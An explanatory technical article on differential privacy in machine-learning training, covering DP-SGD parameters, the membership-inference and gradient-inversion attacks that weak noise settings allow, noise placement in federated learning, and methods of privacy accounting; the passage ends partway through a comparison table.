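# Choosing the Privacy Parameters in Differentially Private Training, and What Leaks When They Are Set Badly

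## What does differentially private training do, and which numbers control it?

Differentially private training fits a machine-learning model so that the finished model reveals little about any single record in its training data. Unlike ordinary training, it limits how far any one example can change the model at each step, then adds random noise large enough to hide a change of that size. This provides a mathematical guarantee, stated as two numbers, ε (epsilon) and δ (delta), that holds whatever an attacker already knows. The standard procedure is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. Meta maintains an open-source library for DP-SGD called Opacus, and Google used DP-SGD to train VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model it released in 2025.

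### Why ordinary training leaks

A neural network learns from gradients. For each training example, the program computes a list of numbers, one per model parameter, that measure how the model's error would change if that parameter moved slightly. Sometimes this list reveals the example completely. A fully connected layer multiplies its input by a table of weights and adds a bias. For a single example, the gradient of each row of weights is the input times an error signal, and the gradient of the matching bias is that error signal alone, so dividing the first by the second returns the input. Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020) proved in *Inverting Gradients* that this works wherever the layer sits in the network. When gradients are averaged over a batch, the same division still gives a weighted mix of the batch's inputs, as Bouros and Liavas (2026) point out in *Gradient Inversion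 through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*.

A finished model is the accumulated result of millions of gradients, so it can leak training data even to outsiders who never see a gradient. *Leak It* (Maricato, 2026) tested Pythia-6.9B, an open research language model, on 500 documents from its training data, each containing a real email address or telephone number. The test prompted the model with the text just before the identifier and sampled it 32 times per document. In 83 cases, the model reproduced the exact identifier and did not produce the same string after an unrelated prompt. Less targeted prompts also work. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) prompted GPT-J-6B 5,000 times with an empty email header, and the model produced 374 distinct addresses that appear in the Enron emails in its training data.

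Such counts need a baseline, because a capable model can also guess text. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) found that OLMo 2 32B, another open model, reproduced ten-token endings of Wikipedia passages about 24% as often when the passages were absent from its training data as when it had trained on them. Maricato's unrelated prompt rules out addresses that the model emits regardless of the prompt, but not those it could guess from a name in the preceding text, so 83 may be somewhat high.

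Models that output only a prediction also leak information about their training data. Knolle and colleagues found that a medical model's predicted probability for a patient's record shifts substantially when that record was in the training set, enough to detect some patients' presence there almost perfectly. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) extends the finding to later records from the same patients, including records made after their health had changed.

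### The definition

Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced differential privacy in 2006, for queries to statistical databases. Their definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one record. Write M for a randomised procedure, which here means the whole training run, and S for any set of possible outputs. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every S,

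Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

One person's record can therefore make any outcome of the run more likely by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. The same bound holds with D and D′ swapped. At ε = 0 and δ = 0, the output does not depend on the data, so the model learns nothing from it. At ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7, and at ε = 2 it is about 7.4. The probabilities come only from the procedure's randomness, not from assumptions about the data, so an attacker's outside knowledge does not weaken the guarantee. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) allows for an attacker who controls every record except the protected one.

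The original definition had only ε. Dwork and other colleagues added δ later in 2006 to cover rare outcomes for which the factor e^ε fails. In the worst case, δ permits a procedure that exposes each record outright with probability δ. With n records, that is δn exposures on average, so the usual advice is to set δ well below 1/n. Gaussian noise, which DP-SGD adds, does not fail this abruptly. Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023) explain in *How to DP-fy ML* that a mechanism with Gaussian noise also satisfies the inequality for any smaller δ, but with a larger ε.

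The phrase "differ in one record" leaves two things open, and both change the meaning of a reported ε. One is how the record differs. Under add-or-remove, D contains the record and D′ does not. Under zero-out, D′ has a blank record with zero gradient in its place. Under replace-one, D′ has some other record in its place. Ponomareva and colleagues treat the same ε as about the same guarantee under add-or-remove and zero-out, and as a roughly twice as strong guarantee under replace-one. This is because, if each record contributes a number between −1 and 1 to a sum, removing a record changes the sum by at most 1, while replacing a −1 with a 1 changes it by 2.

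The privacy unit, meaning what counts as one record, must also be chosen. It may be one training example, one document, or everything that one person contributed. *VaultGemma* (2025) gives a guarantee per sequence of 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Its data pipeline packed several short documents into one sequence, split long ones across many, and could sample the same document up to seven times. Repeated sequences count as separate units.

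A guarantee for one unit implies a weaker one for k units together, in which ε becomes kε and δ becomes k·e^(kε)·δ. Ponomareva and colleagues give the example of a person who contributes 20 examples to a run with ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻²⁴ per example, and whose own guarantee is therefore ε = 40 and δ = 4.7 × 10⁻⁶. The same formula gives ε = 14 and δ of about 0.0009 for a passage that appeared in seven of VaultGemma's sequences. These are upper bounds, and a direct analysis of the group may give smaller values, but ε = 14 allows the probability of an outcome to change by a factor of more than a million. A hospital with several records per patient has the same problem if its guarantee covers single records, and the medical finding above suggests that the patient is the unit that matters.

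### One step of DP-SGD

Song and others published a noisy version of stochastic gradient descent in 2013, for linear classifiers. The loss they used already bounded each gradient, so they had no need to clip. Deep networks offer no such bound. Abadi and colleagues added clipping, together with a much tighter way of adding up the privacy cost, and trained image classifiers on two standard benchmarks. Their algorithm is still the common form. It repeats these operations T times:

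1. Sample a batch. The program includes each of the N training examples independently with probability q, so the batch size varies around an average of qN.
2. Compute a separate gradient for every example in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient to length C. A gradient g becomes g / max(1, ‖g‖/C), where ‖g‖ is its length. With C = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to length 1 and keeps its direction, and a gradient of length 0.3 passes through unchanged.
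4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
6. Divide by the expected batch size, qN.
7. Move the model's parameters a small distance against the result.

Step 3 makes a privacy guarantee possible. It clips each example's gradient separately, so adding or removing any one example changes the sum by at most C, and the noise in step 5 is scaled to C. Ordinary training often clips too, but it can clip the batch's average gradient instead, which lets one extreme example dominate that average.

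After step 5, the program does not use the private data again until the next batch. Under the post-processing property of differential privacy, no computation on a private output can weaken its guarantee unless it goes back to the data. The final weights and every answer the model later gives users therefore have the same protection as the noisy sums, whatever the learning rate or optimiser. The formal guarantee holds even against someone who sees the noisy gradient from every step, who is in a much stronger position than someone who sees only the finished model.

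The division in step 6 is post-processing and does not weaken the privacy guarantee if the divisor is fixed in advance. But N changes when someone adds or removes a record, and some implementations divide by the number of examples actually drawn, which also depends on whether the record was in the batch. The divisor then contains information about the record. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, show that this effect matters more as the number of parameters grows, and that the leakage of a single step can exceed the guarantee computed for the undivided sum.

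### What each number does

A privacy accountant is a program that computes ε, the privacy budget a run has used, from only σ, q, T and δ. The table shows a worked example from 2016 beside a real run from 2025.

| Number | Effect on ε when it rises and the rest stay fixed | Example in Abadi and colleagues | *VaultGemma* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise multiplier σ | falls | 4 | 0.614 |
| Clipping norm C | none | any value | any value |
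| Sampling rate q | rises | 0.01 | about 0.00004 |
| Steps T | rises | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| δ | falls | 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Resulting ε | | about 1.26 | at most 2.0 |

If VaultGemma's 13 trillion training tokens fill about 13 billion sequences (N), its sampling rate q is its expected batch of 517,989 sequences divided by N. Its δ is then close to 1/N, although the usual advice is to set δ well below 1/N.

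VaultGemma's training added less than a sixth as much noise, relative to C, as the 2016 example and took ten times as many steps. Its ε is still of the same order because its sampling rate is some 250 times lower. A lower rate improves privacy because a record does not affect steps whose batches exclude it, and the attacker does not know which batches contained it. Over the whole run, each sequence was sampled about four times on average, compared with about 100 times for each record in the 2016 example.

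Each training step releases more noisy information about the data, so ε rises with the number of steps, but more slowly than the number of steps does. For a million examples, batches of 5,000, σ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, Ponomareva and colleagues give ε = 0.59 after one pass through the data and 4.62 after a hundred passes, about an eightfold increase for a hundred times as many steps.

C does not affect the privacy guarantee because the program scales the noise to it. With C = 1 and σ = 4, one record moves the sum by at most 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 4. With C = 10, those figures are 10 and 40, so the attacker faces the same ratio. *Lap2* (2026) also explains that DP-SGD multiplies the noise variance by C² after the privacy accounting, so C is not part of that calculation. C still strongly affects learning, because a low value shrinks most gradients and distorts their sum, while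 a high value adds more noise.

This section assumes that σ is the standard deviation of the noise divided by C. Some papers report the raw standard deviation instead, and entering that figure into a privacy accountant gives the wrong ε unless C = 1. For example, noise with a standard deviation of 2 gives σ = 2 when C = 1 but σ = 0.5 when C = 4. Raising C without changing the raw noise therefore weakens the privacy guarantee.

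δ differs from the other numbers in that it does not affect training. The developer picks it when reading off the result, and a smaller δ gives a larger ε for exactly the same model.

### The attacker's view

The definition has a second reading, as a limit on guessing. Suppose an attacker knows D and D′, sees the output, and must decide whether the record was in the training data. The attacker can err in two ways. The false positive rate, FPR, is how often the attacker says "present" when the record was absent, and the false negative rate is how often the attacker misses a record that was there. The true positive rate, TPR, is one minus the false negative rate. Now let S in the definition be the set of outputs on which the attacker says "present". The inequality becomes

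TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

At ε = 2 and a negligible δ, an attacker who wrongly flags 1% of the records outside the training set as members can correctly flag at most 7.4% of the records in it.

The bound is a pair of straight lines, one for each direction of the test, and a real mechanism usually protects better than the lines require at most error rates. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) therefore describes a mechanism by its trade-off curve, which gives the lowest false negative rate any attacker can reach at each false positive rate. For Gaussian noise the curve has a simple form. A mechanism satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy, or μ-GDP, if detecting the record is at least as hard as telling whether a single draw came from a standard normal distribution or from one shifted by μ. The paper calls μ = 0.5 reasonably private and μ = 1 borderline. At μ = 3 the attacker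 can hold both error rates to about 7%.

For one step of DP-SGD on the full dataset, μ is the largest possible shift divided by the noise, C/(σC) = 1/σ. With VaultGemma's σ, that would be about 1.6 for a single step, already past borderline, so the whole run reaches ε = 2 mainly because of the low sampling rate.

A single curve also corresponds to endlessly many (ε, δ) pairs, which together make up the mechanism's privacy profile. For μ-GDP, Dong and colleagues give the exact relation, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal:

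δ(ε) = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2).

A mechanism with μ = 1 satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy for all of the pairs (1, 0.13), (3, 0.0015) and (4.4, 0.00001). Reports of "ε = 1" and "ε = 4.4" can therefore describe identical protection, and neither means much without its δ.

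## What can an attacker recover from gradients when the noise is too small?

An attacker who sees a run's noisy gradients may want to learn whether a particular record was in the data (membership inference) or what the record contains (reconstruction). Membership inference needs far less information because it answers a yes-or-no question, so noise that ruins every reconstruction can still let the attacker determine membership almost with certainty. Many published reconstruction attacks stop working at noise levels far too low to hide membership, so their failure doesn't show that membership is protected.

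### Detecting one record in a noisy sum

Consider one step of DP-SGD on the full dataset, so that q = 1. The attacker has everything the formal guarantee allows: the model's current parameters, the noisy sum, every other training record, and a copy of the target record. Only the target's presence is in doubt. The attack has three steps:

1. Compute the clipped gradient of every other record and subtract them all from the noisy sum. The remainder is noise alone if the target was absent, and noise plus the target's clipped gradient if it was present.
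2. Compute the target's clipped gradient g, and take the inner product of the remainder with g divided by its length. This measures how far the remainder extends in the direction of g. All other directions hold the same noise in both cases, so the attacker loses nothing by ignoring them.
3. Divide the result by C.

The attacker now has a single number. If clipping has reduced g to length exactly C, that number comes from N(0, σ²) when the target was absent and from N(1, σ²) when it was present. If the two cases are equally likely beforehand, the best rule is to answer "present" whenever the number exceeds 1/2. This rule fails only when noise pushes the number to the wrong side of 1/2, so the attacker is right with probability Φ(1/(2σ)). A gradient shorter than C is harder to detect.

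| σ | Correct guesses after one full-batch step | Correct guesses after 100 | Most that one step can reveal about the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 69% | 0.007 bits |
| 4 | 55% | 89% | 0.05 bits |
| 1 | 69% | almost 100% | 0.7 bits |
| 0.5 | 84% | almost 100% | 2.9 bits |
| 0.1 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 72 bits |

The last column follows from a theorem in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (Bourne and Allison, 2026), which uses the same pair of distributions to put an upper bound on the average information that training reveals about a record. For one full-batch step, the bound is 1/(2σ² ln 2) bits. Identifying one record among a thousand equally likely candidates takes about 10 bits.

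The column for 100 steps shows how quickly leakage adds up over full-batch steps. The model and the target's gradient change after each step, but the attacker can recompute the gradient and get a new score each time. Over T steps, the sum of the scores has mean 0 or T and standard deviation σ√T. The two means are then √T/σ standard deviations apart instead of 1/σ, and the attacker is right with probability Φ(√T/(2σ)). So a hundred steps at σ = 4 leak as much as one step at σ = 0.4.

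Most runs depend on random sampling to keep an attacker from knowing which batch a sequence would be in. At VaultGemma's σ of 0.614, an attacker who did know could correctly guess whether the sequence was in the dataset 79% of the time from that one training step.

### Rebuilding an input from its gradient

A reconstruction attacker has no copy of the target to test, so the usual method is gradient inversion, which searches for an input whose gradient matches the observed one. The attacker starts from an image of random pixels, then repeatedly computes the gradient the image would produce in the same model and adjusts the pixels to bring that gradient closer to the observed one. The attacker needs the model's architecture, parameters and loss function, which anyone who takes part in the training has.

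*Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) introduced the method. In 2020, Geiping and colleagues instead measured mismatch by the angle between the two gradients, ignoring their lengths, and added a penalty on jagged images because natural photographs are mostly smooth.

The basic search is unreliable. Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Privacy*, recovered a recognisable handwritten digit from a small network's gradient within 200 iterations, but only after choosing network weights on which the search was stable. In their other trials the search often diverged or stalled, and it performed very poorly on larger or multi-channel images.

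Newer attacks use the network's algebraic structure instead, and they work on large batches. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) borrows a technique from error-correcting codes. From a single round of unprotected gradients, an attacker who only observes an honestly trained network recovers 94–100% of the images in ImageNet batches of up to 128. Earlier attacks that solve for the inputs directly recovered about half of a batch of 100, even when the attacker controlled the network's parameters. Averaging a gradient over a hundred examples therefore does not by itself protect those examples.

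Clipping without noise gives little more protection. For a single example, it scales the weight and bias gradients of a fully connected layer by the same factor, so dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradients still recovers the input. The scaling also doesn't affect attacks that compare the angles between gradients.

*Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) reports attacks on vision transformers that clients fine-tune with LoRA, which trains a few small added matrices and freezes most of the network, so each client shares only a small part of the usual gradient. The attacker also makes the network's position embeddings trainable, and their gradients show where in the image each patch belongs. When gradients were clipped to length 4, the reconstructions had a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.77 to the originals, where 1 means identical. The same attack scored 0.79 on unprotected gradients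 of single images from CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs.

### How much noise stops a reconstruction

Gradient inversion tries to match the whole gradient, so noise in every coordinate affects it. In a model with p parameters, noise of standard deviation σC per coordinate has a total length of about σC√p, which can be much longer than the gradient even when σ is tiny. Bouros and Liavas added such noise, with C = 1, to gradients from batches of 32 images. Their three-layer network for CIFAR-10 has about 1.8 million parameters, and the noise became as long as the summed gradient at σ = 0.0046. Some images remained recognisable up to roughly that noise level, but every method they tried did badly at σ = 0.008. For VGG-16, a much larger network trained on ImageNet, some images were still recognisable at σ = 0.0026, although the noise was more than five times as long as the gradient.

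These figures offer little reassurance about membership inference, even though no one would choose σ = 0.005 for a private training run. The membership test uses only one direction of the gradient, where the noise has standard deviation σC regardless of the model's size. At σ = 0.0046, the expected results with and without the target image are more than 200 standard deviations apart. Bouros and Liavas also assume that the attacker knows nothing about the batch, whereas the formal guarantee must hold against someone who can first subtract the gradients of the other 31 images.

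Stopping a more powerful attacker takes much more noise. *Visual Privacy Auditing with Diffusion Models* (Schwethelm, Kaiser and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who can choose the model and the loss, and who installs a single linear layer whose gradient is the input image. DP-SGD then releases a noisy copy of the image, dimmed by clipping. The attacker can undo the dimming by rescaling. To remove the noise, the attacker uses a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into a realistic picture in small steps, and starts it at the step whose noise level matches the leaked image.

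The reconstructions began to differ from the originals at C/σ = 20 (σ = 0.05 when C = 1), but they kept broad features such as colouring and a person's apparent gender. At C/σ = 5 (σ = 0.2), they resembled the originals no more than two random test images resemble each other. With that much noise, the membership test is still correct 99.4% of the time after one full-batch step.

Theory gives a similar picture. Suppose that someone who has not seen the gradients could guess the record, to within some chosen error, with probability κ. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, state a bound, built on earlier work by Balle and others, for an attacker who sees T full-batch steps. This attacker succeeds with probability at most

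exp(−(√ln(1/κ) − √(T/(2σ²)))²),

as long as the first square root is the larger. If the blind guess has one chance in a million, a single step at σ = 1 raises it to at most about 1 in 8,600, and a step at σ = 0.5 to at most 1 in 200. Near σ = 0.19 the two square roots meet, and the bound no longer excludes anything. The noise enters only through T/σ², the square of the separation in the membership test, so many steps wear down this protection too.

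#### Attacks that already know what images look like

The diffusion model in that attack is a prior, meaning knowledge of what faces or photographs look like that the attacker gets from another source. A prior lets the attacker discard the many pixel patterns that fit a noisy gradient but do not look like photographs.

In *Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a diffusion model trained only on faces, without controlling the network under attack. The leaked gradient steers each step as the diffusion model generates an image. They attacked a convolutional network's gradient for one 256-by-256-pixel face at a time and measured image quality by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), where a gain of 10 decibels means the squared error is a tenth as large.

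| Standard deviation of the noise on each gradient coordinate | PSNR of the reconstruction | Typical pixel error, as a share of the brightness range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.1 dB | 1% |
| 0.01 | 28.0 dB | 4% |
| 0.03 | 24.1 dB | 6% |
| 0.1 | 15.0 dB | 19% |
| 0.3 | 9.0 dB | 35% |

The new attack's advantage over earlier ones shrinks as the noise grows. On clean gradients the best earlier method reached 29.4 dB, almost 12 dB below the new one, but with noise of 0.1 the gap was about 1 dB. The results with noise probably overstate what a real attacker could achieve. Image quality rose during generation and then fell as the attack began to fit the noise. Meng and colleagues report the peak, which they found by comparing with the original image, and an attacker would not have the original. The network mattered as much as the noise. On clean gradients from ResNet18, a common image classifier,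 the same attack reached only 10.8 dB.

Other 2026 results fall in the same range. In *FedFG* (2026), reconstructions were still highly recognisable at a noise variance of 0.001, or a standard deviation of about 0.03. In *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 cut the SSIM to 0.31, and a standard deviation of 0.1 cut it to 0.03.

None of these numbers is a noise multiplier. Meng and colleagues do not clip, so nothing limits how far one image can move the gradient, and the same noise of 0.1 hides a gradient of length 0.1 far better than one of length 10. When *Breaking the Privacy Promise* combines clipping and noise, it adds the noise first, whereas DP-SGD clips first. Adding the noise of 0.1 after clipping to length 4 would have given a noise multiplier of σ = 0.025, at which the membership test would practically never fail.

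A diffusion model returns a convincing face even when the gradient holds no trace of the real one, so a realistic image is not enough to show a leak. Schwethelm and colleagues propose that the attacker generate several candidates from the same gradient and trust only the features the candidates share. In their tests, agreement among five candidates estimated the true accuracy well. The prior also has to suit the target. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet photographs did worse on chest X-rays than on faces.

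A weak prior can also make a gradient look safer than it is. Bourne and Allison attacked the same kind of linear model by averaging 44,000 other faces, giving more weight to those that better explained the leaked gradient. At 72 bits of leakage, which is one full-batch step at σ = 0.1, the attack's error was still about 70% of the error from always guessing the average face. Averaging other people's faces limits how closely the attack can match a new one. Bourne and Allison's lower bound on the error is zero at that noise level, so it doesn't rule out a much better attack.

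#### A defence that adds no randomness

Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues ran the basic inversion attack on three versions of the same small digit classifier. The attack worked against ordinary training but produced only noise against DP-SGD with ε = 8. The third version used PDP-SGD, which its designers proposed in 2024 as a more efficient way to achieve differential privacy. PDP-SGD adds a penalty to the loss instead of adding noise to the gradient. The attack's reconstructions from this version were practically the same as with no protection.

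Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues call this surprising in a method with formal guarantees, and suggest that its noise may be too small where parameters are small. Their formula for the loss points to a simpler explanation, because it contains no random term and the gradient is therefore a fixed function of the data. If removing a record changes that gradient, the original gradient goes from probability 1 to probability 0, which violates differential privacy for every ε unless δ is 1. PDP-SGD also matched or beat ordinary training on accuracy in all three of their image classifiers, as one would expect if it acts as a mild regulariser and provides no privacy.

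### Seeing every gradient or only the final model

Most outsiders see the finished model but not the gradients. Hayes and colleagues measured how much this affects the reconstruction of training records, using image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. In both of their attacks, the attacker knows every training record except the target.

Balle and others (2022) attack the finished model, assuming the attacker knows every training record except one. The attacker trains many copies of the model, each on the known records plus a different stand-in for the missing one, then trains a second network to predict the stand-in image from a copy's weights. Given the real model's weights, this network outputs a guess at the missing image. The attack recovers whole images from models trained without differential privacy, but fails at any reasonable privacy setting.

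Hayes and colleagues' gradient attack used full-batch training, subtracted the known records' clipped gradients at every step, and searched for the one image that best explained what remained across all the steps. They ran both attacks on 1,000 images from each dataset and measured the average squared error. At large ε, the gradient attack's error was orders of magnitude lower than the other attack's. The gradient attack began to work well at an ε between 100 and 1,000 on MNIST, and between 1,000 and 10,000 on CIFAR-10.

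Those budgets are very large. In full-batch training with δ = 10⁻⁵, ε = 100 corresponds to a separation √T/σ of about 10.6, at which the membership test errs less than once in ten million tries. Reconstruction may still be possible at smaller ε, because the gradient attack used no knowledge of what digits or photographs look like beyond the permitted range of pixel values. An attacker with a good prior needs less information from the gradients.

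The comparison also does not prove that a finished model is safe. Part of the gap may come from the weakness of the older attack, which Hayes and colleagues describe as far from optimal. In some special cases, the final model alone provably has a stronger privacy guarantee than the full set of gradients. For deep networks in general, the safe assumption is that the attacker sees all the gradients.

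### Who sees the gradients in federated learning

Attackers do see individual gradients in federated learning, a common way to train a shared model on data that stays with its owners, such as phones or hospitals. In each round, a server sends the current model to a group of clients, each client trains on its own data and returns an update, and the server averages the updates. The server, or anyone who intercepts the traffic, can run any of the attacks above. If the server picks the clients for each round, it also knows who took part, so random selection doesn't hide their participation from it.

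The protection then depends on who adds the noise and when. Suppose 100 clients each clip their whole update to length C, and the design sets σ = 1 for the noise on the sum. The last column gives the chance that a server that sees every update can tell, in one round, whether a particular client's update contains a given contribution of length C.

| Who adds the noise | Noise on one client's update | Noise on the sum | Server's correct guesses |
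|---|---|---|---|
| The server, after summing | none | C | 100% |
| Each client, one share | 0.1C | C | almost 100% |
| Each client, the full amount | C | 10C | 69% |

The first two arrangements produce the same model with the same guarantee against outsiders, but neither gives any real protection against the server. Each client's share of the noise is small because the variances of independent noise add, so 100 shares with standard deviation 0.1C sum to noise with standard deviation C. With 10,000 clients, each share would have standard deviation 0.01C. Reporting "σ = 1" for such a system is correct for the sum but overstates the noise on each update by a factor of 100.

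The last arrangement is local differential privacy, in which each client runs DP-SGD on its own data. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues describe it as the typical choice in federated learning. It protects clients from the server but reduces accuracy, because the averaged update carries ten times as much noise as it would under central noise. That factor grows with the square root of the number of clients.

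Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that masks each update so that the server can recover only the sum, is meant to avoid that drawback. Each client then needs to add only a small share of the noise, but the protection depends on the protocol as well as on σ. In the LOKI attack, the server gets around the masking by sending inconsistent models to different clients, and *ARES* (2026) describes its own inversion attack as compatible with that method. A server that does this may again be able to isolate one client's update, protected only by that client's share of the noise.

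Clients that drop out cause a less obvious failure. When phones lose their connection in the middle of a round, their shares of the noise are lost too. If 30 of the 100 clients disappear, the noise on the sum falls from C to 0.84C, and the chance of detecting a given contribution in the sum rises from 69% to 72%. If 75 disappear, σ falls to 0.5 and the chance rises to 84%. A privacy accountant that still assumes σ = 1 will underestimate the privacy budget spent in every such round. Clients who collude with the server reduce the noise in the same way, since they know their own noise and can subtract it.

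The remedy is to set each client's noise share for the fewest honest survivors the system will accept in a round. If that minimum is 70, each client adds 0.12C instead of 0.1C, and the sum has 1.2C of noise when everyone stays. If fewer than 70 remain, the round has to end before the server unmasks the sum. The server cannot add the missing noise itself, because it would know exactly what it had added.

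## How do noise, sampling rate and number of steps become a privacy budget?

A privacy accountant measures how much one noisy step can reveal, lowers that figure because the batch is random, adds up the result over T steps, and converts the total into an ε at the chosen δ. For the run worked through below, the crudest method of adding up gives an ε of about 220, and the best methods give about 1.

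### The privacy loss of one step

The privacy loss of an output is the natural logarithm of how many times more likely the output is with a given record in the data than without it. A loss of 2 means the record makes the output e², or about 7.4, times more likely. Because the output is random, its privacy loss is random too, and a privacy accountant works with the distribution of that loss.

In the membership test for one full-batch step, the attacker ends up with a single number x, drawn from N(0, σ²) without the record and, at worst, from N(1, σ²) with it. The privacy loss at x is

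ℓ = (x − 1/2) / σ².

With the record present, ℓ has a normal distribution with mean 1/(2σ²) and standard deviation 1/σ. At σ = 4, the mean is 0.03 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so a loss above 1 is very rare. At σ = 0.5, the mean and standard deviation are both 2, so a loss of 6 is only two standard deviations above the mean.

A formula in Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz (2021), in *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy*, turns such a distribution into a budget. If L is the loss with the record present, then

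δ(ε) = E[max(0, 1 − e^(ε − L))].

Outputs with a loss below ε add nothing to δ, while those with a loss far above ε add almost their whole probability. For one full-batch step, this average equals the μ-GDP formula given earlier, with μ = 1/σ.

Many texts instead use an older shortcut, σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε. *PLRV-O* (Yang, Stout and colleagues, 2025) states it for ε below 1. The shortcut is safe, but it overstates ε and so leads to more noise than necessary. With σ = 5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, it gives ε = 0.97, while the exact formula gives 0.73.

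### What random sampling gains

Under Poisson sampling the record enters the batch with probability q. With the record in the dataset, x now comes from N(1, σ²) with probability q and from N(0, σ²) otherwise. The loss becomes

log(1 − q + q·e^ℓ),

where ℓ is the loss the same x would have had in a full-batch step. At q = 0.01 the effect depends heavily on the size of ℓ:

| Loss without sampling | Loss with q = 0.01 |
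|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.9 |
| 8 | 3.4 |

Sampling shrinks a small privacy loss by a factor of roughly 1/q, but it can subtract only about log(1/q), which is 4.6 here, from a large one. If an output is strong evidence that the record was in the batch, it is also evidence that the record was in the dataset, and the low prior chance of being picked offsets only part of that evidence. Sampling therefore helps a great deal when σ is large and nearly all losses are small, but much of the benefit disappears when σ is well below 1 because large losses become common.

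### Adding up the steps

Each step draws fresh noise, so the probabilities of successive outputs multiply and their privacy losses add. The losses add even though each gradient depends on the model produced by earlier steps, because the attacker has already seen the outputs of those steps. Accounting methods differ in how much of each step's loss distribution they keep when adding the losses.

Basic composition gives each step one (ε, δ) pair and sums each value over all steps. For the 2016 run with q = 0.01, σ = 4, T = 10,000 and δ = 10⁻⁵, a δ of 10⁻⁹ per step gives an ε of about 0.022 per step after sampling, for a total of about 220. The privacy loss would reach that total only if every step produced its worst plausible loss.

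Real losses are sometimes positive and sometimes negative, and they largely cancel. Advanced composition uses this. If one step is (ε, δ)-differentially private, then k steps are (ε′, kδ + δ′)-differentially private with

ε′ = ε·√(2k log(1/δ′)) + k·ε·(e^ε − 1).

The first term covers the random fluctuation of the sum and grows with √k. The second covers the small average loss per step, which does not cancel. For the 2016 run, Abadi and colleagues computed ε = 9.34 with this kind of theorem. The theorem still reduces every step to one (ε, δ) pair, and Gopi and colleagues point out that no single pair is right for the whole run.

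#### The moments accountant and Rényi differential privacy

Abadi and colleagues' moments accountant keeps more of the distribution of the privacy loss L. It computes the logarithm of E[exp(λL)] for a range of values of λ, up to 32 in their experiments. A large λ gives more weight to large losses. These log moments add over steps, and a standard tail bound converts their sum, A(λ), into a budget with δ = exp(A(λ) − λε). The accountant uses the λ that gives the tightest bound. The 2016 run then has ε = 1.26 instead of 9.34, and at 40,000 steps ε is 2.55 instead of 24.22.

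Ilya Mironov recast the method in 2017 as Rényi differential privacy, or RDP. RDP bounds the Rényi divergence of order α, which is the log moment at λ = α − 1 divided by λ. Yang and colleagues give the bound for Poisson sampling over T steps, at whole-number orders:

RDP(α) = T/(α − 1) · log Σₖ (α choose k)·(1 − q)^(α−k)·q^k·e^((k² − k)/(2σ²)),

with k running from 0 to α. For full batches, q = 1, only the term with k = α survives, and the bound becomes αT/(2σ²). An RDP value converts to a budget by

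ε = RDP(α) + log(1/δ)/(α − 1),

minimised over α. Balle and others published a tighter conversion in 2020, which replaces the last term by log(1 − 1/α) − log(δα)/(α − 1).

Converting from RDP to (ε, δ) overestimates ε, because a set of moments does not capture the full distribution of the privacy loss. With full batches, σ = 10, T = 100 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the older conversion gives ε = 5.3 and the newer one gives 4.7. The exact value is 4.4, since the hundred steps together are equivalent to one Gaussian release with μ = √T/σ = 1. RDP remains popular because it takes little compute, and its running time does not depend on the number of steps.

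#### Numerical accountants

Numerical accountants keep the entire distribution of the loss. Some call it the privacy loss distribution (PLD) and others speak of privacy loss random variables (PRV), but the calculation is the same:

1. Work out the distribution of the loss for one step from σ and q.
2. Cut off its extreme tails and round it to a fine grid of values.
3. Combine T copies of it. Adding independent random quantities means convolving their distributions, and a fast Fourier transform turns convolution into multiplication, so T steps become a T-th power.
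4. Read off the smallest ε for which the formula for δ(ε) meets the target δ.

Rounding error must not make the reported ε smaller than the true one. *Connect the Dots* (2022) constructs the best possible pessimistic rounding for a given grid, which never understates the privacy loss, and an optimistic rounding that never overstates it. The true ε lies between the two results. Gopi and colleagues made the calculation practical for long runs. Their method's running time grows roughly with √T, where T is the number of steps, compared with T^1.5 for the best earlier method. Their upper and lower bounds nearly coincide.

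The accounting procedure in *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping* (2026) computes ε from σ, the dataset size, the batch size, the number of epochs, the target δ and two settings for the grid. TensorFlow's *tf_privacy.compute_dp_sgd_privacy_statement* takes the same training quantities and uses RDP unless the user selects PLD.

For the 2016 run, the methods compare as follows.

| Method | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ |
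|---|---|
| Basic composition | about 220 |
| Advanced composition | 9.34 |
| Moments accountant | 1.26 |
| RDP with the 2020 conversion | about 1.04 |
| Central limit approximation (explained below) | about 0.94 |

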